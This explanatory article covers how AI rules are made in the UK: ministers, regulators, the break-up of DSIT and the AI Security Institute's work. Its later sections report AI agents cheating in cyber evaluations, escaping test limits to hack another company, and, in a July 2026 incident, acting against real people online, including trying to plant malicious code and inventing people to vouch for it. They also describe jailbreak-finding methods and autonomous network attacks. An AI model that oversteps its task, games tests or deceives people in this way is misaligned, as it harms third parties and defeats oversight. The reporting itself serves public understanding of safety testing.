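# Who Shapes AI Rules in the UK: Government, Regulators, Companies, Think Tanks and Parliament

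## How are rules for AI made in the UK?

The United Kingdom has no general law on artificial intelligence and no single regulator for it. The rules that apply to an AI system come from older laws on subjects such as data protection and discrimination, a few recent laws that mention AI by name, regulators that each oversee one field, and promises that AI companies have made to the government but have no legal duty to keep. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, called this legal landscape "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It found that many regulators deal with some of the harms from AI, but no single body coordinates those regulators.

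### Whitehall, Westminster and the regulators

British political writing uses two London place names as shorthand. Whitehall means the central government departments and their civil servants, the staff who stay in post when the government changes. Ministers, who are politicians, run the departments. Westminster means Parliament, which consists of the elected House of Commons and the appointed House of Lords.

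Government ministers sit in Parliament, and their party normally holds most of the seats in the House of Commons. Most new laws therefore start as drafts in government departments, and Parliament then debates, amends and usually passes them.

An independent regulator is separate from both the government and Parliament. Parliament usually creates one by passing an Act that sets out what it regulates and what powers it has. Ministers often choose the people who lead it, but they do not decide its individual cases. For example, Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces online safety law, but a minister cannot order it to fine a particular website.

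### The four kinds of rule

An Act of Parliament has the most force. Both Houses vote on a bill, the monarch formally approves it (Royal Assent), and the Act then binds everyone it covers until Parliament changes it. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, for example, received Royal Assent on 29 April, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes a new criminal offence in the Act aimed at AI models optimised to produce child sexual abuse material. Parts of an Act can take effect later than Royal Assent. Some sections of this one applied at once, but others had to wait for ministers to set a date.

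*Secondary legislation*, a guide from the think tank the Institute for Government, defines the term as law made by somebody other than Parliament, usually a minister, under a power in a "parent" Act. It binds people just as an Act does, but a court can quash it if the minister has gone beyond what the parent Act allows. Parliament plays a much smaller part than it does in making an Act. By the Institute's count, about three quarters of pieces of secondary legislation follow the negative procedure, in which the minister usually signs the rules and lays them before Parliament, and they stand unless members vote them down. Under the affirmative procedure, the Commons, and usually the Lords too, must debate and approve them. Under either procedure, members can amend the text only in a very few cases, according to the Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament. Otherwise they must accept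 or reject the rules as a whole.

How much a minister can do by this route depends on the wording of the parent Act, which can be broad for AI. Section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the Secretary of State amend almost any provision of the Online Safety Act 2023, the main law on harmful material online. The purpose must be to reduce the risks to people in the UK from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit or assist certain serious crimes. Lawyers call this a Henry VIII power, because it lets a minister change an Act without Parliament passing a new one. An "AI service" here is any internet service that can generate content with AI, even if that is only a small share of its content, including chatbots and image generators. Ministers could give these services the duties that social media and search companies already have, extend those duties to providers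 abroad, and let Ofcom demand information and impose fines.

The power concerns illegal content and crime, and ministers may not use it to change the Online Safety Act's definition of harm. It would not, for example, let them order a company to submit a new model for safety testing. Ministers had not used the power by 12 October 2026, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026). They must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they lay draft regulations first. The law firm DLA Piper noted in May 2026 that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would also let ministers use secondary legislation, in this case to bring more services under cyber security law or update the security requirements.

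Regulators make the third kind of rule, through enforcement decisions and guidance. When a regulator investigates a company and fines it or orders it to change its practices, the decision binds that company, subject to appeal. Guidance explains how the regulator interprets the law. It usually isn't binding by itself, but a company that ignores it risks later enforcement based on that interpretation. For example, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) updated its guidance on how existing data protection duties apply to AI. Some Acts also provide for formal codes of practice, which carry more legal weight than ordinary guidance.

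The fourth kind is the voluntary agreement. At a summit in November 2023, leading developers committed to share their most powerful models with governments for testing. The government has also signed memoranda of understanding, which are written agreements that are usually not legally binding, with individual companies. A company that breaks a voluntary agreement may lose goodwill and make a law more likely, but no regulator can fine it for doing so. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the government sees a new model before release or hears about incidents, or that a company acts when its own safety assessment differs from the public one.

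### The sector-based approach

British governments have taken a sector-based approach to AI, leaving most of its regulation to existing regulators, which each apply existing law in their own field. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) lists data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety among these fields. The European Union instead passed a single AI Act.

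When an employer uses AI to sift job applications, data protection law covers what it does with the applicants' personal details, and equality law forbids it to discriminate. Most of those duties would be the same if a manager sifted the applications by hand. The attraction of relying on existing laws is that they address the harm, whatever technology is involved, and the officials who apply them already know the field.

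The approach took its present form in a white paper, the British term for a document in which a government sets out policy it intends to pursue. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published the UK government's *AI regulation* on 29 March 2023. It had five principles for existing regulators to interpret and apply, which the law firm Macfarlanes, in *What does a pro-innovation approach to AI mean for UK regulation?*, lists as follows:

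- safety, security and robustness, so that a system works reliably and resists attack
- transparency and explainability, to a degree that suits the use
- fairness, which includes not discriminating unlawfully
- accountability and governance, so that somebody answers for what the system does
- contestability and redress, which means that people can challenge a decision and get a remedy

The principles had no legal force. *Pro-innovation AI regulation proposal zeroes in on tech's unpredictability*, a press account from the time, quotes the government as saying it expected to give regulators a statutory duty later to have "due regard" to the principles. The Sunak government left office without creating that duty.

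The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then led on AI, asked a number of regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024 and offered £10 million to build up their expertise. It did so in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the response to the public consultation on the white paper. According to the minister's foreword, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all supported the approach. That is not very surprising, since it placed no new legal duty on any of them.

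The approach has now outlasted two prime ministers:

- **November 2023:** Sunak's government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU agreed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI.
- **July 2024:** Labour, led by Keir Starmer, replaced the Conservatives after promising binding regulation of the few companies that build the most powerful models, a promise that has not yet produced a bill.
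- **July 2026:** Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as Prime Minister and broke up DSIT, moving AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government.

Burnham's ministers have kept the approach. The government said in a written answer in the House of Lords in September that existing regulators deal with most AI systems "at the point of use" (Goldsmith and Wood, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said in early December that Britain relies on sector-based oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*.

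It is much less clear whether the five principles still guide regulators. The government's website now marks the white paper as a publication of the Sunak government, and the September answer restated the approach without mentioning the principles. Regulators that built the principles into their own plans in 2024 may well keep using them, but it seems safest not to treat them as current instructions. They are also easy to confuse with a newer set of principles, on AI safety, which Burnham announced on 30 November 2026 while answering questions from senior MPs. One of those MPs recorded the announcement in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

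The Sunak government itself described a weakness in this approach. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts, so no single regulator covers all their uses. A hiring tool, by contrast, has one main use and a few obvious regulators. DSIT wrote in 2024 that frontier models posed a particular challenge to rules based on context, and made a case for binding requirements on the small number of organisations that develop them. It also argued for waiting, saying that a law passed before anyone understood the risks could forfeit the benefits of AI and still fail to address the dangers.

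More than two years later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights made a sharper version of the objection. It argued that large developers have too much freedom to pass legal liability on to the businesses that use their systems, which are often smaller and less able to spot faults. In the hiring example, the employer would answer to the regulators, while the developer of the underlying model might never hear from them. The committee wants a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The government has not gone that far, but a spokesperson told Business Quarter in September 2026 that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient".

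### Who can require what

To judge how much an announcement about AI matters, a reader can first check whether the body behind it has any legal power to carry it out. Many of the best-known bodies in British AI policy have no such power. The table summarises the general position.

| Actor | What it can require by law | What it can only ask for or recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament (Westminster) | Anything it puts in an Act; it can also reject secondary legislation | Changes to the text of secondary legislation, with few exceptions |
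| Parliamentary committees | Evidence and documents for their inquiries | New laws and policies |
| Ministers and departments (Whitehall) | Whatever an existing Act lets them require, often through secondary legislation | Voluntary commitments from companies; action by independent regulators |
| AI Taskforce, which advises the Prime Minister | Nothing | An overall government strategy on AI |
| AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models | Nothing | Access to models before release; fixes for the faults it finds |
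| Regulators such as Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority | Information, changes in conduct and fines, within the powers in their Acts | Good practice beyond the legal minimum; new powers from Parliament |
| Frontier AI companies | Nothing | Lighter, clearer or different rules |
| Think tanks, trade bodies and campaign groups | Nothing | Changes to law, policy or company behaviour |

Organisations can influence AI rules without having the legal power to make them. AISI cannot require anything of the government, but ministers depend on what its technical specialists tell them. It has more than 100 of these specialists, according to the AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. Companies cannot require anything of the government either, but they decide whether AISI can see a model before its public release. Committees can count on a response from the government,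 which had two months to reply to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, for example.

### Why so much of this happens in London

The simplest explanation is that Parliament and the main departments are in London, a few minutes' walk apart, and people who want to influence them set up nearby. When Narayan wrote to the chair of the Commons business committee about AI regulation in September 2026, his address at 70 Whitehall shared the first half of its postcode with the chair's at the House of Commons. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, AISI is based there, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in the city.

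Being close helps because the work involves many meetings, some at short notice. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes one day of hearings in October. MPs heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain why they had left over safety, and put that evidence straight to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. They then questioned AISI and senior officials.

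The ICO is an exception, as it has long had its main office in north-west England. Burnham has also opened a second prime ministerial headquarters, No.10 North, in Manchester. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) lists local economic growth and devolution (the transfer of power to the regions) as moving to No.10 North, but not AI strategy.

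## Which parts of government are in charge of AI?

Three departments now share the AI work that DSIT used to lead. Rishi Sunak created DSIT in February 2023 from parts of the business and culture departments. That gave science and technology their own minister in the Cabinet, the group of senior ministers that makes the government's main decisions. Andy Burnham abolished DSIT in July 2026 while appointing his first Cabinet. AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI went to the Cabinet Office. Innovation and science went to the business department, which became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST, or BIST on some official pages). Online safety, telecoms and the Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds the government's websites and online services, went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS).

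That outline is slightly too simple, because all three ended up with some AI work. Ministers gave MPs a fuller breakdown in September, which Koopman (2026) described in detail in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*. The table combines that breakdown with the July announcements and with City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’*, which reported where research funding would go. It also covers three departments that took over little or nothing from DSIT but have a say in AI policy. Their ministers' names come from the CIA's *United Kingdom*, a directory page of 23 July 2026.

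| Department | Minister in charge | Work that bears on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet Office | Louise Haigh | Overall AI strategy; AI in the public sector; AISI; the AI Taskforce |
| DBIST | Jonathan Reynolds | AI growth, investment and infrastructure; semiconductors, quantum technology and robotics; public research funding; the Sovereign AI Fund |
| DCMS | Lisa Nandy | Online safety; telecoms; cyber security policy; GDS; digital skills; government relations with Ofcom and the ICO |
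| Treasury | John Healey | Public spending; the AI Economics Institute, which it shares with the Prime Minister's office |
| Home Office | Shabana Mahmood | Crime, policing and domestic security |
| Foreign Office | Ed Miliband | GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the National Cyber Security Centre |

### The Prime Minister's office and the AI Taskforce

The Cabinet Office traditionally coordinates the other departments. In July Burnham merged its core staff with his own to form the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet (OPMC), which also includes No.10 North in Manchester. Antonia Romeo leads the OPMC, according to BCS's *All change in government departments for the tech sector*. As Cabinet Secretary, she is the country's most senior civil servant. Some official announcements place AISI in the Cabinet Office and others place it in the OPMC, but for most purposes the two names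 mean the same thing, and AISI now sits close to the Prime Minister.

The AI Taskforce directs and carries out the government's AI strategy and leads the effort to get the public sector using AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Its chair, Lord Vallance, was the government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023 and then science minister until the July changes. Because he is no longer a minister, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, answers to Parliament for what the Taskforce does.

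It is harder to say who runs the Taskforce. Vallance reports directly to the Prime Minister. The Taskforce reports to Romeo and Narayan, and the launch announcement described Narayan as leading it. Ollie Ilott, a senior civil servant, is in charge of its officials, according to Civil Service World's August report, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Most likely, Ilott manages the staff, Narayan takes the political decisions, and Vallance advises and can go straight to Burnham if something stalls.

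The Taskforce's remit also seems to have grown. In July the Cabinet Office described it in terms of better public services, growth and prosperity, and said almost nothing about risk. The Taskforce then gained a security adviser, and on 12 October Narayan told Parliament that it was leading work on resilience to AI's dangers as well as on AI's benefits.

That adviser is Jade Leung, who until the end of September was the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI and AISI's chief technology officer. She gave up both full-time roles for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She is now AISI's vice-chair, advises the Taskforce on security, and has a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The government promised a new adviser to the Prime Minister "in due course". Burnham does not appear to have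 named one by early December, so the post is probably vacant. The adviser has no legal power but can put a technical argument to the Prime Minister without going through a department.

### The AI minister

Narayan was already the junior minister for AI in DSIT when Burnham promoted him to attend Cabinet without being a full member. The Institute for Government counts five ministers with this status. Narayan can argue his case when the Cabinet discusses AI, but he does not run a department. He works in both the Cabinet Office and DBIST, where Haigh and Reynolds outrank him.

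Government Transformation's *Monthly recap* lists his responsibilities, which include AI policy, data infrastructure, AI for science, the government's Sovereign AI programme, the adoption of AI across the economy, and AI growth zones (the areas the government has chosen for data centres). Most of these are about growth and fit DBIST, but his statements to Parliament on AI security come from the Cabinet Office.

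A letter sent on 4 September shows how this works in practice. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee that used to oversee DSIT, addressed it to Narayan at both departments. In the letter, House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked about an incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. She also asked about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, who had taken a job at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. A different minister, Chris McDonald, replied about ARIA two weeks later because DBIST oversees the agency. McDonald (2026) left the AI safety questions for Narayan to answer separately. McDonald is also a minister in two departments, DBIST and health.

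This is a small inconvenience for a committee chair who knows Whitehall well, but it would be a larger one for a charity or start-up that needed a single answer covering both research and safety.

### The Treasury, the Home Office and the National Cyber Security Centre

The Treasury controls public spending, so a plan to enlarge AISI, for example, would need its agreement. It is also interested in AI as a source of growth. In June 2026, when Starmer was still Prime Minister, the Chancellor of the Exchequer (the finance minister) held a summit on getting businesses and workers to use AI. The government aimed to make Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7 group of rich democracies, according to *Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package* by techUK, the technology industry's main trade body.

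The Treasury also has an interest in financial regulation. In January the Chancellor and two secretaries of state wrote to the Bank of England about AI-driven innovation in finance. The Bank replied in April with *The Bank and the PRA’s response to HMT, DSIT and DBT* (Breeden and Woods, 2026). Ministers often deal with independent regulators this way, asking publicly what they are doing and usually getting a reply.

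The Home Office leads government policy on crime and took the Crime and Policing Act 2026 through Parliament. It also sets policy on how the police use AI, such as facial recognition. The Security Minister, a post with long-standing ties to the Home Office, is responsible for a National Cyber Action Plan that will cover AI-enabled attacks.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives technical advice on cyber security and helps organisations deal with serious attacks, but it does not regulate anyone. Ministers are responsible for cyber security policy, which they have moved between departments. DSIT took it over from the Cabinet Office in June 2025, according to one of DSIT's last publications (DSIT, 2026). A little over a year later it moved again, to DCMS.

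If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, the experts on the attack would be in GCHQ, the experts on the agent would be in the Cabinet Office, and the policy officials would be in the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). The October measures on AI agents include joint planning by the NCSC, AISI and DCMS for roughly this kind of incident.

### Who would have to agree if a chatbot harmed a child?

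Suppose a chatbot encourages a 14-year-old to hurt herself, and the government comes under pressure to respond. Ofcom would decide whether the company had broken the Online Safety Act, while ministers would have to decide whether the law needed to change.

Nandy would lead, because DCMS is responsible for online safety. It also now has sole oversight of Ofcom, which it used to share with DSIT, and must get a proposed ban on social media for teenagers through Parliament. She might turn first to section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act, which allows the Online Safety Act to be extended to AI services. The power belongs to "the Secretary of State", which in British law means any one of them, so legally she could sign the regulations alone. However, it covers only illegal content and certain crimes, such as encouraging serious self-harm. Nandy would probably need a different power or a new Act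 to deal with a chatbot that coaxes a lonely child into spending every evening with it, because that isn't a crime.

Her signature might be enough in law, but politically she would need her colleagues. By convention every minister must defend the government's decisions in public, so ministers expect a chance to object beforehand. The lead minister normally writes to the members of a Cabinet committee, a smaller group of ministers whose decisions bind the whole government, as the Cabinet Office's *List of Cabinet Committees* explains. She then has to settle any objections. In this case she would probably hear from:

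- Narayan and Haigh, who are responsible for AI strategy and for AISI, whose staff could advise on whether a proposed safeguard would work
- Reynolds, whose department wants AI companies to invest in Britain and would worry about the cost to them
- Mahmood, if the plan involved the police or the criminal law, and the Justice Secretary, Alex Norris, if it created a new offence
- Healey, if it needed public money

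Until this summer, a committee on digital and technology policy would have been a natural place to discuss the proposal. Burnham abolished it when he cut Cabinet committees and sub-committees from 12 to seven, as Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) reported. The proposal would now go to a committee with a broader brief, whose members may know less about the subject.

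The hardest disagreement would probably be between Nandy and Reynolds. Under DSIT, one secretary of state was responsible for both children's safety online and attracting AI companies, and could settle conflicts between the two inside the department. That was quicker, but it also meant that one side could lose the argument without the rest of the Cabinet hearing it. This is harder now that each side has its own secretary of state.

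### Was it a good idea to break up DSIT?

The government gave two main reasons, which support different arrangements. Baroness Smith, the leader of the House of Lords, told Parliament that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy". If so, the work should be spread among the departments it affects. The AI Taskforce rests on the opposite idea, that a single team near the Prime Minister gets more done. The Cabinet Office modelled it on the taskforce that secured Britain's Covid vaccines, which Vallance helped to set up in 2020. The two ideas can coexist if the centre sets the strategy and the departments carry it out. But the comparison with vaccines is generous, because that taskforce had one job and everyone could see whether it had succeeded, while the goals in the Cabinet Office's fact sheet, "growth, prosperity and public sector transformation", are much harder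 to check.

The Cabinet Office argued that the new DCMS should oversee print, broadcasting and social media together because the old boundaries between them have dissolved. DBIST was meant to support an innovation from basic research through to a growing company.

*Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, by Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, made the fullest case against the break-up. Dunlop argued that DSIT could look at AI "in the round", alongside other new technologies, the infrastructure they need and the government's own digital plans. Now the AI minister works across two departments, and neither has GDS, which includes the government's in-house team for building AI tools. She also warned that rearranging departments can cost hundreds of millions of pounds in new IT systems, equalising salaries and lost working time, though that is a general figure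 and not an estimate for this case. She conceded that DSIT had struggled at first to make other departments listen, but said Burnham should have given it more backing.

Critics disagree about how much being in the Cabinet Office helped GDS. The journalist James Ball thinks the move to a department with little political weight weakened GDS. His *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026) attributes GDS's early successes after 2011 to the Cabinet Office's power to make reluctant departments cooperate. Dunlop notes that GDS struggled to transform government from the Cabinet Office too, and doubts that running AI from there will do much for adoption. Both could be right about different periods. If Dunlop is right, though, the Taskforce can't rely on being in the Cabinet Office to get departments to use AI.

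Ball's article also includes reactions from three people who know this area well, and these are more mixed than the headlines of the time suggested. Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the Institute for Government, mostly criticised DSIT itself, citing low morale, constant restructuring, slow progress on important policies and too much deference to American technology companies. These are arguments for changing something, but the government did not make them, and another restructuring may not solve the problem of constant restructuring.

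GDS co-founder Tom Loosemore pointed out how finely the changes had divided responsibility for AI. The team that builds AI tools went to DCMS, AI adoption and emerging technologies went to the business department, and AISI and the Taskforce went to the Prime Minister's office. Ball concluded that nobody may have proper control of AI, and doubted how much of the work Narayan would oversee day to day.

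Rachel Coldicutt, a technology consultant, predicted that DCMS would concentrate on online safety and Reynolds on foreign investment, while more ambitious plans for technology faded. She expected that people who work on technology policy would need to talk to three times as many officials. After six hectic years, she thought a quieter period might be welcome if somebody used it well.

Computer Weekly's *Digital downgrade* was harsher, calling the result "a mess" and concluding that Burnham had significantly downgraded technology. That is only partly true for AI. Technology lost a full Cabinet member dedicated to it, but AI gained a minister who attends Cabinet and a team working alongside the Prime Minister. The criticism applies better to cyber security and digital government, since each is now one subject among many in a large department.

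### What ministers admitted in September, and what has changed since

Onwurah warned in the summer that breaking up DSIT could fragment policy and overload the departments that took on its work (Trendall, 2026, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*). She then wrote to Haigh, Reynolds and Nandy to ask what the changes meant in practice (Civil Service World, *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*). The three ministers replied on 8 September, with Haigh signing for the Cabinet Office.

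The ministers admitted that, seven weeks after the announcement, a small number of policy areas still had no department. Neither did some corporate functions, the internal services that keep a department running, and some staff did not yet know where they would work. The ministers expected to settle all this by the end of September, according to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026). A consultant who works closely with the government seems to have been about right when he told Ball in July that he expected to get nothing done before September or October.

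Several things have become clearer since the summer:

- **Data protection:** Nandy takes over responsibility for the ICO, as Koopman reported in September.
- **Research funding:** McDonald's letter of 18 September confirmed that DBIST oversees ARIA.
- **AI security:** Narayan speaks for the government on AI agents and AISI, and does so from the Cabinet Office.
- **Scrutiny by MPs:** the Commons planned a larger committee to oversee DBIST, while Onwurah's committee would keep only the Government Office for Science in its official remit.

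Ministers do not appear to have published a final list of where the leftover functions went. The government's web page for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology lists the three departments that divided its work, but not which of them does what.

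## What does the AI Security Institute do, and what powers does it have?

AISI tests frontier models, researches their risks and advises ministers on what it finds. It has no legal powers. Parliament did not create it, and its staff are civil servants in the Cabinet Office. Ministers often call its testing independent. AISI is independent of the AI companies but not of the government, which funds it, appoints its leaders and can change what it works on.

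### From a taskforce to the Cabinet Office

Sunak's government set up the original team in 2023 to give itself technical experts. The team was first called the Foundation Model Taskforce, then the Frontier AI Taskforce, and became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November. By May 2024 it had just over 30 researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, close to several of the companies whose models it tests, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*.

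Starmer's government changed the name to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. A minister told Parliament that the institute was focusing on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would work more closely with the NCSC and the Ministry of Defence's scientists, and a new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI.

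AISI's subject matter changed less than its new name suggests. It has since published research on chatbots that flatter their users, on AI and workers' productivity, and on whether AI systems say they are AI when asked. But its links with the intelligence agencies grew. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* revealed that Adam Beaumont, who had been GCHQ's chief AI officer, took over as interim director in autumn 2025. He replaced the founding director, Ollie Ilott, who now leads the AI Taskforce's officials. When Burnham abolished DSIT in July 2026, AISI moved to the Cabinet Office.

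### Who runs AISI, and how much money does it have?

Henry de Zoete became director in August 2026, and Beaumont returned to GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete had advised the government on AI, helped set up the institute and started a company that found people cheaper energy deals. Some press reports in December called him chief executive.

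On paper, he leads AISI as an equal with a chief research officer. The June 2026 advert for his job, the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, put the director in charge of policy, national security and operations, and the chief research officer in charge of the science. Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer in August. He had worked at AISI from the start, according to his official UK government biography, *Nate Burnikell*, although UKTN described him as joining the organisation. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, was chair in June, and Jade Leung is now vice-chair.

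According to the advert, AISI had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical. Older articles often give much smaller numbers because AISI has more than tripled its technical team since May 2024. AISI put its mid-2026 funding at £66 million a year. It also has priority access to publicly funded supercomputers that cost more than £1.5 billion, which is separate from its own budget. The government does not appear to have published a new budget for AISI since it moved to the Cabinet Office.

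Much of the money goes on people who could earn more elsewhere. In August AISI advertised a job managing cyber research projects at up to £145,000, almost half of it a special allowance for technical skills. The director's pay range started at £100,000. A government team that paid ordinary civil service salaries would probably struggle to hire anybody who had trained a frontier model.

### How does AISI test a model?

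For example, AISI recently tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a company's computer network without human help, and published the results in some detail.

The AI Security Institute can't test every model, so it concentrates on those likely to match or beat the best existing ones on general-purpose abilities, a criterion it set out in October 2024. GPT-6.2 Astra clearly met it.

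**Getting access.** According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI gave AISI a version of the model before release, and AISI tested it from 10 to 13 November. The cyber safeguards were off. Companies normally train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and run separate filters that block attempts to get round the refusals. AISI asks companies to disable some of these protections so it can find out the most a model can do. If the model refused to hack anything, the testers would learn very little about its hacking ability.

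AISI uses two main kinds of task to test models' cyber abilities. The simpler kind is a capture-the-flag challenge, a self-contained puzzle in which the model must exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of data. AISI compares the results with human performance, for example by estimating how long an expert would need. Digital Today reported that in spring 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished one of these puzzles in 10 minutes 22 seconds, while AISI estimated that a human expert might need about 12 hours. The model failed more than a quarter of the time on the hardest set.

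The more realistic kind is a cyber range, a simulated network of computers with its own services and weaknesses. The model has to plan a whole attack, chain many steps together and recover when something fails. For GPT-6.2 Astra, AISI used a range named Zero Energy, which simulates the network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike in earlier ranges, AISI did not plant a weak route for the model to find.

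AISI tests a model on the same task many times, because it may succeed once and fail the next time. It gave 12 attempts to GPT-6.2 Astra, for example. AISI also has to decide how much time and computing power to allow for each attempt. In 2026 it found that raising these limits makes models look more capable and changes how fast the field seems to be moving.

**Reading what the model did.** AISI's researchers use automated tools to search the record of a model's steps, and then read it, because a model can reach the right answer in a way nobody intended. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A test score could therefore be misleading if nobody has checked it against the record.

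**Sharing the results.** The company and the government normally see results first. For its first two years, AISI mostly shared them with no one else, as its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledged. In February 2024, techUK (2024) reported that AISI would keep detailed results and methods private so that nobody could use them to manipulate the tests. AISI now publishes much more, including a summary and a technical report on Zero Energy, both released on 1 December. OpenAI had published its own safety report on the model on 17 November, four days after AISI finished its work on the range.

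Cyber testing is one part of AISI's work on a major model. Other teams examine whether the model can help with biological or chemical weapons, how hard its safeguards are to break, and whether it would copy itself, manipulate people or sabotage research when given the chance.

### What has the testing found?

AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models since November 2023. It graded cyber tasks by how much experience a person would need to do them. Models succeeded about half the time on apprentice-level tasks, compared with less than 10% two years earlier, according to Computer Weekly. For the first time, a model had completed an expert-level task, which would require a person to have up to ten years' experience. The length of cyber tasks that models could finish by themselves was doubling about every eight months.

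The report also found that safeguards had improved. AISI's testers try to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to break its safety rules on almost any request. This took them minutes on older models and several hours on newer ones, but several hours of work would not stop a determined criminal. In February 2026 AISI published an automated method that could find universal jailbreaks even in the best-defended systems.

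These numbers are now out of date. By May 2026 AISI was reporting that the doubling time had shortened and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. Models have also improved on its ranges. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The later version was also the first model to complete a range that simulates an industrial control system.

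Zero Energy was supposed to stay difficult for some time, but two models solved it the first time AISI used it. The table combines figures from Constantin and from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
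| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The much-quoted figures of five hours and $50 come from GPT-6.2 Astra's single fastest run. Some coverage also compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range, but that comparison doesn't show how long human hackers would have taken to complete it.

AISI was more struck by how the two models got into the network. They treated it as a research problem, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its ranges before.

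There are several reasons not to read the result as proof that the model could break into a real company:

- Nobody was defending the network. It had automated security controls but no security team to notice the intruder and respond.
- A mistake in the set-up gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold.
- The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users.
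- The public version of the model has safeguards, which AISI's version did not.

The mistake in the set-up matters most for judging whether the models can break in from outside, which AISI plans to test separately next time. It seems to matter less for comparing them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt on the same range, so the foothold alone did not make the task easy. AISI noted that this older model might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. It also called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because its testers may not have got the best out of any of the models.

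The other model ministers have named is Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan told MPs on 12 October that AISI was testing it to find risks early and check its safeguards. He did not say whether Google had released it, and AISI does not appear to have published any results for it by early December. AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so nobody can yet use the range to compare them with Google's or Anthropic's.

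### What happened when one of AISI's own tests went wrong?

In July 2026 AISI's own testing caused a security incident. AISI had given agents a cyber challenge with their safety filters off and access to the open internet so they could download tools. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, in 10 of those runs an agent went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations online. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

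AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of noticing something odd on 28 July, but the behaviour had started on 25 July. General security monitoring caught it, rather than anyone watching the test. AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and had not revisited that decision quickly enough. In some runs it had also set the task up wrongly, so the agent believed it had no legitimate way to succeed. That error doesn't fully explain what happened, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

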